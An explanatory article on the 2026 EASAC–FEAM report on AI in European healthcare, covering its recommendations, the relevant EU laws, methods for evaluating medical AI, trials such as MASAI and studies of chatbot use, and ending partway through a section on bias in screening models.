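# The 2026 EASAC–FEAM report on AI in European healthcare

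## The report, its authors and its ten recommendations

*AI in European Healthcare* is a policy report on how the European Union should test, regulate and supervise artificial intelligence in medicine. Two federations of academies produced it: the European Academies' Science Advisory Council (EASAC), through which national science academies jointly advise EU policymakers, and the Federation of European Academies of Medicine (FEAM). They launched it in Brussels on 30 September 2026. Its ten recommendations are not binding unless the EU or a national government turns them into law, funding or guidance.

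The launch took place one afternoon at a venue on the Avenue des Arts. According to EASAC's *“AI in European Healthcare” Report Launched*, officials from the European Commission's AI Office and its health department discussed regulation and accountability on the first panel. The second panel, on trust and practical use, included speakers from the European Hospital and Healthcare Federation and the European Patients' Forum. The publication page for EASAC's *AI in European Healthcare* is dated 30 September, but some coverage points to October because the press took up the story a little later. Europa Press' *Expertos europeos reclaman una “supervisión humana estricta” para la IA sanitaria* (2026) appeared on 1 October, and Wilman (2026), in *Wetenschappers waarschuwen*, covered the report for the Dutch trade magazine Zorgvisie on 9 October.

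### Who wrote it

FEAM's members are national academies of medicine and the medical sections of science academies. FEAM's *Artificial Intelligence in healthcare* (2019) gives their number as 19. FEAM also belongs to SAPEA, a consortium of academy networks that reviews evidence for the European Commission, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

The project took more than three years from first outline to publication. The two federations finished a joint scoping paper in January 2023 and discussed it at a conference in Sweden that May (FEAM, 2026). Work on the report began in 2024, when EASAC asked its member academies to nominate experts. The Czech Academy of Sciences posted the request on 4 June (*EASAC call for nomination of expert*, 2024) and gave its institutes until 17 June to reply. Candidates needed a CV and a letter of recommendation from their institute's director.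 EASAC sought ethicists, lawyers, surgeons, radiologists, epidemiologists, data scientists, biomedical engineers, and people who knew electronic health records or had experience of patient advocacy.

The working group had 22 members, including the two co-chairs. EASAC's *AI in European Healthcare* project page gives countries for the other 20, six of whom come from outside the EU (two from the United Kingdom and one each from Norway, Switzerland, Serbia and Israel). FEAM's list also has 22 names, but it includes FEAM's executive director, Louise Abboud, instead of Rui Nunes of Portugal. The members include Alison Noble, an Oxford professor of biomedical engineering who also sits on EASAC's council, according to EASAC's *Collaboration between human expertise and AI*, and the Spanish mathematician David Ríos Insua, who worked mainly on security.

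André Knottnerus chaired the group for EASAC, where he also co-chairs the standing panel on biosciences and public health. His counterpart from FEAM was Luis Martí-Bonmatí, a radiologist and FEAM's vice-president. Martí-Bonmatí runs the medical imaging department at La Fe hospital in Valencia and is scientific director of EUCAIM, an EU-funded project that pools cancer images for AI research (European Science-Media Hub, *Can we balance AI innovation in healthcare with data privacy*, 2026). His EUCAIM role gives him first-hand knowledge of the obstacles to sharing data across borders, but the project also stands to gain if the EU follows the group's recommendations on data sharing.

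Martí-Bonmatí told Europa Press that the members all agreed AI should support health professionals, not replace them. He said it was harder to turn that principle into concrete advice for 29 national health systems that differ in funding, regulation and digitalisation. Members disagreed most about how to balance regulation and innovation. They all wanted strict human oversight of high-risk medical AI, but they also knew that overly rigid rules would hold back clinically valuable tools. They also argued over how far to impose common data standards when each country runs its own health system. He calls the result "deliberately balanced", which may be why several of the recommendations are so general.

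### Why the academies want action now

Knottnerus said at the launch that "now is the time to act" if Europeans want to entrust their health to AI, because AI is reaching clinics and hospital offices faster than many health systems can evaluate it for themselves, govern it and monitor it. EASAC adds that leading AI researchers have warned of losing control of the technology, and takes this as a sign of how hard the risks are to foresee. Knottnerus's argument doesn't depend on those warnings, because a hospital can lack the staff to check a scan-reading program even if the warnings prove wrong.

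"AI" here covers several different kinds of software. The most familiar is image analysis, in which a program trained on many scans marks possible signs of disease on a new one. MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority, gives the example of algorithms that flag suspicious findings on a mammogram in seconds. Such programs can also reorder a radiologist's list to put urgent cases first.

Risk prediction uses records more than images. A model uses facts such as age, test results and earlier diagnoses to estimate the probability that a patient will develop a disease or get worse.

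Language-model assistants draft consultation notes, summarise long records and answer patients' questions. Administrative tools handle appointments, staffing, billing and paperwork, and the European Commission's *Shaping the Future of AI in EU Healthcare* credits such automation with reducing burnout among clinicians. These two categories overlap. A program that writes up a consultation is doing office work, but if it gets a dose wrong in the note, the error can reach the patient.

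*Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems* (2026), from the World Health Organization's regional office for Europe (WHO/Europe), is the usual source for figures on how widely European health systems use AI. It draws on a survey of countries. According to UNRIC's summary, 74% of EU countries (20 of 27) use AI in diagnostics and 63% (17 of 27) use chatbots to support patients. These are percentages of countries, not of hospitals, doctors or patients, and they don't measure whether AI reads most of a country's scans or only a few. The data are also getting old, since WHO/Europe collected them between June 2024 and March 2025.

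Only 43% of healthcare professionals report using AI in practice, according to the European Commission, which describes a "deployment gap". The European Science-Media Hub cites a March 2026 study in which 94% of healthcare providers said they already use AI or plan to. That figure includes both hospitals that rely on AI every day and hospitals that have only budgeted for it next year. These two figures and the previous one could all be correct, because they measure different things.

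None of these findings measures the gap Knottnerus describes between the spread of AI and the ability to check it. The nearest thing to evidence is another WHO/Europe finding, that nearly half of the member states have created dedicated jobs for AI and data science in health. That is at most 13 of the 27, and 20 use AI in diagnostics, so at least seven use it without such jobs. This fits his claim but is only suggestive, because a country might evaluate its AI in some other way, such as through a university.

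### The ten recommendations

The academies start from the principle that Europe should treat AI like any other healthcare measure, which means proving its benefits, understanding its risks and continuing to monitor its performance. FEAM adds that technical accuracy alone is not enough to help patients. For example, a program that detects a certain kind of fracture almost without fail would leave patients no better off if the hospital's doctors were already finding every one.

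The comparison with other treatments is good up to a point. A pill's chemical make-up stays the same after approval, but a developer can update software every month, and a model's accuracy can fall when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts seeing different patients. The third demand, continuous monitoring, is therefore more important for AI than for most drugs.

The ten recommendations spell the principle out. In plain words, they are:

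| No. | Aim | What EASAC and FEAM want policymakers to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prove added value | Require open evaluation of AI's net benefit before and after deployment, covering health outcomes, safety, security, equity, quality of life and value for money |
| 2 | Write EU-wide guidelines | Cover study quality, bias, performance on new patients and sites, cost-effectiveness and environmental impact |
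| 3 | Widen the ethics | Add effects on society, the duties of institutions, global impacts and consequences for later generations |
| 4 | Remove practical obstacles | Pay for systems that can exchange data, align national rules, train staff and fit AI safely into daily work |
| 5 | Build a learning health system, one that routinely uses data from care to improve later care | Support secure data platforms and feedback loops, with clear accountability |
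| 6 | Share data | Reward cross-border exchange that uses common standards, protects privacy and makes plain who looks after the data |
| 7 | Educate people | Fund training for clinicians, developers and decision-makers |
| 8 | Keep the public's trust | Require a say for those affected in the design of systems, notice when AI is in use and an accessible way to seek redress |
| 9 | Set research priorities | Favour work on transparency, bias, clinical testing, use in practice, equity and long-term effects |
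| 10 | Strengthen oversight | Settle who is accountable, and set up independent monitoring, audits and ways to correct faults |

Only two of the ten recommendations explicitly call for an obligation. The academies write "mandate" in the first and "require" in the eighth. The tenth would probably need legislation too, since an auditor without legal powers can't make a company or a hospital fix anything. Most of the others call for spending, encouragement or guidance. A government could accept all of those and still let a hospital buy a system that nobody has tested on patients like its own.

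Some of the advice is also only partly new. Recommendation 8 calls for those affected to have a say, and according to UNRIC, 22 of the 27 member states (81%) already report involving stakeholders in shaping the rules for AI in health. But "stakeholders" can mean companies or professional bodies rather than patients, and WHO/Europe still urges governments to consult patients and the public more widely.

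The working group makes two further proposals outside the numbered list. It wants developers to try out AI in regulatory sandboxes before wider use. These are supervised, time-limited settings where companies test a product while regulators learn how to apply the rules to it. The group also proposes funding research into methods that give reliable results from smaller, carefully selected datasets.

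EASAC summarises this in three calls to policymakers. The first is that the EU should regulate proactively, by considering long-term consequences before AI is in wide use and by making the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, consistent with existing laws on medical devices and health data. The second is to put equity and trust first. AI can deepen existing inequalities, such as those between men and women or between rich and poor countries, and the academies want fair access, public involvement and openness, including about AI's environmental footprint.

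The third call is for coordination across the EU, because differing national rules make AI harder to supervise and use at scale. The academies ask for common standards, joint oversight and easier exchange of anonymised data between countries. FEAM words the three calls slightly differently and adds "sovereignty" to the second. It doesn't define the term on its project page, but the concern is presumably the one Martí-Bonmatí raised at the launch, that health systems could come to depend on individual technology companies.

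The calls and the recommendations conflict in places. Common standards take away some of the national freedom that the working group argued about, and every new evaluation requirement adds to the cost of bringing a useful tool to patients. The academies clearly think these drawbacks are justified, but they don't rank their ten aims, which leaves ministers with little help in choosing between them.

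### The laws behind the recommendations

The academies want to influence both how the EU applies existing laws and the Commission's planned initiative on AI in healthcare. EASAC's *“AI in European Healthcare” Report Launch* lists four laws that the working group examined: the AI Act, the Medical Device Regulation, the European Health Data Space and the Product Liability Directive. The first headline call also mentions the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law.

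The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties according to risk. Its strictest requirements short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems, though a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The Act classifies systems by what they do. Many AI medical devices count as high-risk, but a program that only books appointments normally would not, so EASAC's statement that the Act classifies the health sector as high-risk is slightly imprecise.

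Several other laws would apply if a company developed a program that looks for lung cancer on CT scans and a hospital wanted to buy it. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) governs whether the company may sell the program for that purpose, and a related regulation, the IVDR, does the same for tests on samples such as blood. The AI Act adds duties for the company as provider and for the hospital as deployer, the Act's word for an organisation that uses a system. The GDPR protects the patients whose scans the program reads. If the company wants to check the program against other countries' records, the European Health Data Space regulation sets the terms for reusing them for research. If a defect in the program harms a patient, the Product Liability Directive determines when the manufacturer has to pay compensation.

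One program therefore falls under five laws, drafted at different times for different purposes. The working group regards the AI Act and the European Health Data Space as an important foundation but finds gaps in how they apply to healthcare in practice. Martí-Bonmatí's list of what is still missing begins with clear specifications for showing that a system benefits patients across different populations and settings.

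## Showing that a medical AI system benefits patients

The first two recommendations from EASAC and FEAM address the gap that Martí-Bonmatí describes. The academies want to make evaluation of AI's net benefit compulsory, and they ask for EU-wide guidelines on matters including the quality of the evaluation studies.

Neither recommendation specifies how much evidence is enough, so a company could count a test on old scans as an evaluation, while a hospital could insist on a randomised trial. The academies seem to have trials in mind for at least some products, since Academia Europaea's *Launch event of the new EASAC-FEAM Report* (2026) lists "randomised and pragmatic trial designs" among the subjects the working group examined.

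Evidence for a medical AI program can be divided into five levels. At the lowest level, developers measure how accurate the program is on stored data. They then test it on patients from other places or later years, and after that they check whether it changes what clinicians decide. Studies at the fourth level test whether patients end up healthier, and those at the highest level assess whether the gain justifies the cost. A program can do well at one level and fail at the next, so buyers need to know which level of evidence a company's claim is based on.

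### What accuracy figures mean

Suppose a hospital runs a program on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the disease it looks for. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that the program flags. Specificity is the share of healthy patients that it correctly leaves alone. If both are 90%, the results look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Healthy | 95 | 855 | 950 |
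| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The program catches 45 of the 50 ill patients but also flags 95 healthy people, so only 45 of its 140 alarms (32%) are right. This share is the positive predictive value. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider it more relevant in the clinic than sensitivity. A doctor who sees an alarm wants to know how likely the patient is to be ill.

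The positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. If 200 of the 1,000 patients were ill, 69% of the same program's alarms would be correct. If only five were ill, as might happen when a health service screens people without symptoms, about 4% would be correct. A company that tests its product in a specialist clinic can therefore accurately report a much higher value than the product would achieve in screening.

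Accuracy, the share of all patients the program classifies correctly, is even less informative. Here it is 90%, but a program that never raised an alarm would score 95%.

Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no, and these need other measures. The most familiar is the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher risk than a randomly chosen healthy one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration measures whether the probabilities are right. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten patients with an estimated risk of 10% turns out to be ill. If a developer divided every probability by 100, the AUROC would stay the same because the patients would still be in the same order, but doctors would see a risk below 1% for even the sickest of them. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures and want every study to report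 AUROC, calibration and a measure of whether the model leads to better decisions.

### Net benefit

Whether a model leads to better decisions depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary biopsy, and net benefit takes this difference into account, unlike sensitivity and specificity. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares net benefit to a trader's profit, with true positives as income, false positives as expenditure, and an exchange rate to convert one into the other.

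The exchange rate comes from asking doctors and patients how high the risk of disease must be before treatment becomes worthwhile. ("Treatment" can also mean a biopsy or a referral.) Call that risk p. At exactly p, the expected gain from treating equals the expected harm. If B is the benefit of treating an ill patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one, then p × B = (1 − p) × H, which makes H equal to p/(1 − p) times B. A doctor who would act at a risk of 10% is therefore treating a missed case as nine times worse than an unnecessary intervention. Putting this weight on the false positives gives the formula:

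Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and n is the number of patients. For the program above, with p at 10%, the sum is 45/1,000 − (95/1,000) × (0.1/0.9), or about 0.034. This is equivalent to finding 34 ill patients in every 1,000 with no false alarms. Treating nobody would score zero, and treating all 1,000 patients would score about −0.056, because the 950 unnecessary treatments outweigh the 50 useful ones. So the program is worth using, at least for doctors who would act at a 10% risk.

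Other doctors could reach a different answer from the same data. If the treatment is dangerous and p is 40%, the program scores about −0.018, and patients would be better off if nobody used the program. It breaks even when p is 32%, which is its positive predictive value. Treating everyone beats the program only when p is below about 0.6%. A decision curve plots the scores over a range of reasonable values of p, so that readers can find the score for the value they would choose.

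Van Calster and colleagues use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between a conservative and a more advanced operation. Clinicians from several countries set the risk threshold for the advanced operation at between 5% and 40%. Across that range, ADNEX did better than giving every woman the advanced operation or giving it to none.

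At a threshold of 10%, the model's net benefit was 0.44. Because 49% of the women had cancer, giving everyone the advanced operation would have had a net benefit of about 0.43 by the same formula. The model therefore added little at that threshold, despite its high AUROC of 0.91. It should add more for doctors who worry more about needless surgery.

Ewout Steyerberg, who co-wrote both papers, was a member of the academies' working group, according to FEAM. Still, "net benefit" in the first recommendation is much broader than the formula because it also covers factors such as equity and cost. The formula only weighs correct alarms against false ones, and it assumes that acting on an alarm helps patients as much as doctors expect.

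### New patients and real users

The ADNEX figures come from an external validation, a test on patients from a different place, period or setting. The developers built the model with data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and the test used data from 894 women in a study that ran from 2015 to 2019. Internal validation is easier because developers only need to hold back some records from the original population, but it can't show how well the model works when the patients, equipment or local habits differ.

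Early guidance on external validation called for at least 100 to 200 patients with the condition (or without it, if that group is smaller), and a hospital checking a program for a rare disease may take years to collect that many. Van Calster and colleagues warn against ranking two products by results from different datasets, because the patients may differ more than the products do. A program with good average accuracy can still be less accurate for some groups of patients.

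The OECD's *AI in healthcare* proposes organising such tests centrally across the EU, using outside data and publishing the results on leaderboards. It also proposes a register of medical AI systems that carry the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules, with information on how each was clinically validated. Hospitals could then at least see whether anyone had tested a product outside the place that developed it.

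Even a model that works well on new patients may not improve care when a person has to act on its output. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, cite an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone beat both groups. In another, doctors with a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and the model alone again did best. Clinicians often find it hard to tell when to trust such advice, so a more accurate model may not help much without improvements in how it presents its advice or how staff learn to use it.

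### Choosing a trial design

To find out whether the software helps patients, researchers have to compare patients whose care involves it with similar patients whose care doesn't. They can't simply compare hospitals that bought it with hospitals that didn't, because hospitals keen to adopt AI probably differ in other ways too. Randomisation avoids this problem by leaving the choice to chance, but researchers still have to decide what to randomise.

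The simplest option is to randomise individual patients. This gives the most precise estimate for a given number of patients and suits software that handles one case at a time without changing how staff treat the next. Image analysis software often works this way, since a radiologist can read one mammogram with the program's marks and the next without them.

A tool that advises doctors is harder to test this way. A doctor who sees its advice about one feverish child may remember it when treating the next, who is in the comparison group. Researchers therefore use a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns whole units such as clinicians, wards or hospitals. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues chose this design for a trial in Kenya (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026) because clinicians could not realistically switch between working with and without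 the software.

A trial that randomises clusters needs more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes and each additional one adds less information. The factor by which the sample has to grow is called the "design effect", usually calculated as 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of patients per cluster and r is the correlation between their outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues expected about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a correlation of only about 0.006. Even so, their planned 9,000 patients carried roughly as much information as 6,000 would have in an individually randomised trial.

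In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital starts without the software, and all of them eventually adopt it in a random order. This design is a good choice when a health service has already decided to buy a system, or can only install it at a few sites at a time. Its weakness is that other changes over the same months can affect the results. If care is already improving, for example, the software can look more effective than it is unless the analysis corrects for that trend. Updating an AI system halfway through the trial would also mean that the last hospitals test a different product from the first.

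A trial is more pragmatic the more closely it follows everyday care, and all of these designs can be pragmatic. Staff use or ignore the software as they normally would, and researchers admit most ordinary patients. This suits AI because much of its effect depends on whether busy people pay attention to it. But a disappointing result is harder to interpret, because the software's advice may have been poor or staff may have ignored good advice.

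Researchers also have to choose which outcomes to measure. According to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026), the outcomes that matter most to patients, such as deaths, depend on many things besides the software, while those that are easier to attribute to the software tend to be less clinically important.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial shows how much a large trial can establish. It compared AI-supported breast screening with the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. ecancer describes it as the first randomised trial of its kind. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues), published in The Lancet in January 2026, reports the main results.

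In the AI group, a program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomised 105,934 women and later excluded 19, leaving 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

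The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers diagnosed after a screening that found no cancer and before the next round, or within two years if that screening was the woman's last. They include tumours that radiologists overlooked and tumours that grew quickly after the screening.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
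| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers (stage T2 or above) | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method is not much worse than the old one. The researchers decided beforehand to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher with AI-supported screening. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. Lund University reported 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. A difference of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.41), so the data don't show that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers.

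The stronger result is that radiologists with AI found more cancers (29% more, according to ecancer) without raising more false alarms. In interim results, AI reduced screen-reading work by 44%. That reduction could be reason enough for a country short of radiologists to adopt the method, provided that patients are no worse off.

It is unclear how much patients benefited from the extra cancer detections. The published percentages imply that screening detected about 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group (338 versus 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 or so were presumably tumours that standard screening would have caught at the next round, and finding them sooner may help. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Detecting such tumours is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment without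 benefit. It also inflates sensitivity, because harmless tumours count as correct detections. Somewhat reassuringly, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue and are more often harmless.

Gommers and colleagues report no data on deaths, and they present the lower counts of large and aggressive tumours as descriptive. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* therefore goes too far in saying that AI has now improved the outcomes of patients with breast cancer. Kristina Lång, who led the research, wants further studies of later screening rounds and of cost-effectiveness, according to Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*.

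The women also came from only four screening sites, all in southwest Sweden, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), an earlier paper from the trial. AI would save much less work in a country where a single radiologist already reads most mammograms.

### Trials of language models

The randomised evidence on language models is newer and less encouraging. In an Oxford-led study published in Nature Medicine in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Participants imagined they were at home with the symptoms, named the conditions they suspected and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups could each consult a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search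 or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

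The transcripts show where communication between users and models failed. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but usually alongside wrong ones, and users weren't good at telling which to believe. Small differences in wording could also lead to very different advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

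Tests without human participants would not have revealed any of this. The models mostly passed exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the human participants with a second language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to the human scores. If the EU's guidelines accepted exam scores or simulated patients as proof that a public chatbot is safe, these three models would have passed.

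The study is limited because its participants weren't actually ill or frightened, and because it collected data between August and October 2024 with models that developers have since replaced with much stronger ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but don't know whether real users would benefit. The 34.5% figure therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of people using today's chatbots, though the case for testing with real users doesn't depend on it.

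Clinicians should be better than the public at supplying the right facts and spotting a bad suggestion. The Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues tested this with real patients. Its software, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check what clinicians typed into the electronic record and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The trial covered 103 clinical officers and 9,691 of their patients at 16 clinics. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care.

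The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The direction probably changed because the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. The adjusted difference wasn't statistically significant either, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so AI may have a small benefit but is unlikely to have a large one.

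The AI group did produce better notes, with about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But clinicians could copy the software's suggestions into the notes, so the improvement may partly reflect the model's writing rather than the clinicians' reasoning.

Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases. The panel thought just 28% of the clinicians' decisions to follow or disregard the advice were justified. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of AI Consult in live care, calls this kind of problem the "model-implementation gap". It too found no significant difference in patient-reported outcomes.

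*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the most positive result, from a trial that randomised individual patients at two hospitals in China. Before seeing a specialist, some patients talked to a chatbot that took their history and wrote a referral report. Their consultations lasted 3.14 minutes on average, compared with 4.41 minutes without the chatbot. They also found communication easier, and doctors rated the coordination of care far higher.

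However, patients first spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so it saved time for doctors but not for patients. The comparison also favoured the software, because the control group's referral reports contained only age and sex. Tao and colleagues chose consultation length and ratings as their main outcomes, which do not show whether anyone's health improved.

### Whether the gain is worth the money

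The highest level of evaluation is health technology assessment, in which public bodies compare the benefit of a new treatment or device with its cost, usually to advise on whether the health service should pay for it. They often measure the benefit in quality-adjusted life years, where one such year is a year in full health. If a health service will pay up to a certain amount per year gained, it can express the health benefit in money and compare it directly with the cost.

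The earlier example of 1,000 patients can illustrate this, with invented prices. Suppose doctors working alone would find 40 of the 50 ill patients and raise as many false alarms as the program does. The program finds 45, so it adds five. If early treatment gives each of those five a tenth of a quality-adjusted year, the total gain is half a year. At €30,000 per year gained, that is worth €15,000, or €15 for each patient who goes through the program. If the total cost per patient, including treatment, is higher than that, the program is a bad purchase, however accurate it is.

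Few hospitals have the information to do this calculation. A study of AI in European healthcare found high implementation costs, no clear reimbursement rules and no comprehensive evaluations of what AI adds to existing methods, according to Simmons & Simmons' summary, *A new study on the implementation of AI in healthcare*.

Cost figures can also mislead. In Kenya, the language model cost only $0.04 per patient and spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15, so the software seemed to pay for itself. Agweyu and colleagues point out that counting the full cost of owning and running the system could change that. The antibiotic saving also came from an analysis they had not planned in advance.

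### Are trials too slow for software?

MASAI began recruiting in April 2021 and reported its main result almost five years later. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024, and the journal accepted their paper a year later. Developers may replace a model several times in that time, so a trial's results can be about a product that is no longer sold. Requiring a new trial for every update would also favour large companies and could keep patients on an inferior version while they waited.

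But randomisation causes little of the delay. The Kenyan trial enrolled its patients in 12 weeks and followed each for 14 days, and then almost a year passed before publication. MASAI took so long mainly because interval cancers need two years to appear, and a study without randomisation would have needed equally long follow-up.

Trials can also test a way of working that outlasts any one version of the software. MASAI tested whether one radiologist can safely read the mammograms that software rates as lower-risk. If a new version sorts stored mammograms at least as well as the old one, there is good reason to expect similar results. Tests on stored data are much weaker evidence for chatbots, because Bean and colleagues found that scores on stored questions didn't predict how well real people would do when using one. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a "temporal benchmark", which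 seems a sensible way to treat any trial of a language model.

A hospital could also randomise its updates, giving each new version to a random half of its clinicians for a few weeks, comparing the results through the electronic records, and then extending it to everyone or withdrawing it. The Kenyan clinics already controlled access through each clinician's login, so the technology is less of an obstacle than detecting small effects. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as hospital admissions and deaths, far more than one hospital could supply in a few weeks.

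For many tools, therefore, the practical course is to begin deployment after good external validation and randomise during the roll-out. This would fit the academies' demand for evaluation both before and after deployment. A full trial beforehand is most justified when software removes a human check, as when one radiologist reads a mammogram instead of two, because the program's errors are then less likely to be noticed.

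## Bias, unequal access and wider social costs

A program can perform well on average in a trial and still work badly for one group of patients. Martí-Bonmatí told Europa Press that models trained on limited data can give results biased by a patient's sex, age or country if nobody validates them on other populations. EASAC adds ethnicity and socio-economic status. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review, cites a test of software that outlines skin lesions in images. The software scored 0.904 out of 1 on light skin and 0.744 on dark skin for how closely its outlines matched reference outlines.

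### How a model comes to work worse for some patients

The simplest cause of bias is missing data. A model learns from examples, so if few of them come from a certain group, it is unlikely to learn how disease looks in those patients.

More data won't correct a model's bias if the labels are wrong. Labels are the answers the model is trained to give, and developers usually take them from records of past care. Suppose a health service wants a model to identify patients who need extra help, and the developer uses past spending as the measure of need. Patients who struggled to see a doctor will have cost little, so the model learns to rate them as healthy, however many of them are in the data. Missed diagnoses have a similar effect because they leave ill patients recorded as healthy.

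Good care can also distort the records. If doctors treat one group effectively, fewer of its members fall ill than the model predicted, so the model appears to exaggerate their risk. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) deals with this by estimating what would have happened to those patients without treatment.

A new hospital may also have different equipment. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography program on British data. It would have recalled for further checks 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer scanner and 6.3% of those whose images came from an older one by the same manufacturer. Disease rates also differ between sites, and where a disease is rarer, a larger share of the alarms is false.

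The last cause is the decision threshold, the fixed score above which many programs raise an alarm. If ill patients in one group tend to get lower scores than ill patients in another, the same threshold misses more of them. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes a test by Glocker and colleagues, who set one threshold for each model so that the false positive rate across all patients was 20%. They measured performance in each group as sensitivity minus the false positive rate. In detecting fluid around the lungs, the models' performance was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. In recognising X-rays with no abnormality, it was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women.

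Developers can't prevent all bias by leaving sex or ethnicity out of the data. Sybil, a model that estimates lung cancer risk from CT scans, can predict a person's sex, height, weight and smoking status from the scan alone.

### What an overall figure can hide

Suppose a program examines 1,000 people who have a disease, 900 from a majority group and 100 from other groups. Its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, is 90% for the majority group and 75% for the others.

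| | Ill patients | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 810 | 90 | 90% |
| Others | 100 | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| All | 1,000 | 885 | 115 | 88.5% |

If a company reports only the overall figure of 88.5%, the program looks almost as good as it is for the majority, even though it is two and a half times as likely to miss an ill patient from the smaller group. The gap could be much larger without changing the overall figure. The program would still reach 88.5% if it missed all 100 patients in the smaller group and found 885 of the other 900.

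*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this worst case. If S is the overall sensitivity and x is the group's share of the patients, the lowest possible sensitivity for the group is 1 − (1 − S)/x, or zero if that is negative. The paper applies the formula to Lunit Insight CXR, a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84% across the studies collected. Women made up 47% of the patients, so sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. (Strictly, x should be the group's share of the ill patients, which may differ.) This is only a lower limit, and the actual sensitivity for women may be as high as for men.

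Buyers often have no way to find out whether a product works equally well for different groups of patients. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products. Only 77 of the studies gave both the number of patients and the program's performance by sex, age or ethnicity, and only eight did so for ethnicity. Neither recent studies nor those funded by the manufacturer were significantly more likely than others to report performance by group.

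### Evidence from cancer screening

Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, looked for such gaps in three models, including the deep learning models Sybil and Venkadesh21. Developers had trained those two on scans from a large American screening trial. Gaur and colleagues tested the models on 5,911 scans from 3,492 participants in the same trial, using only scans that had not been used in training. White participants provided 93% of these scans and Black participants 3%.

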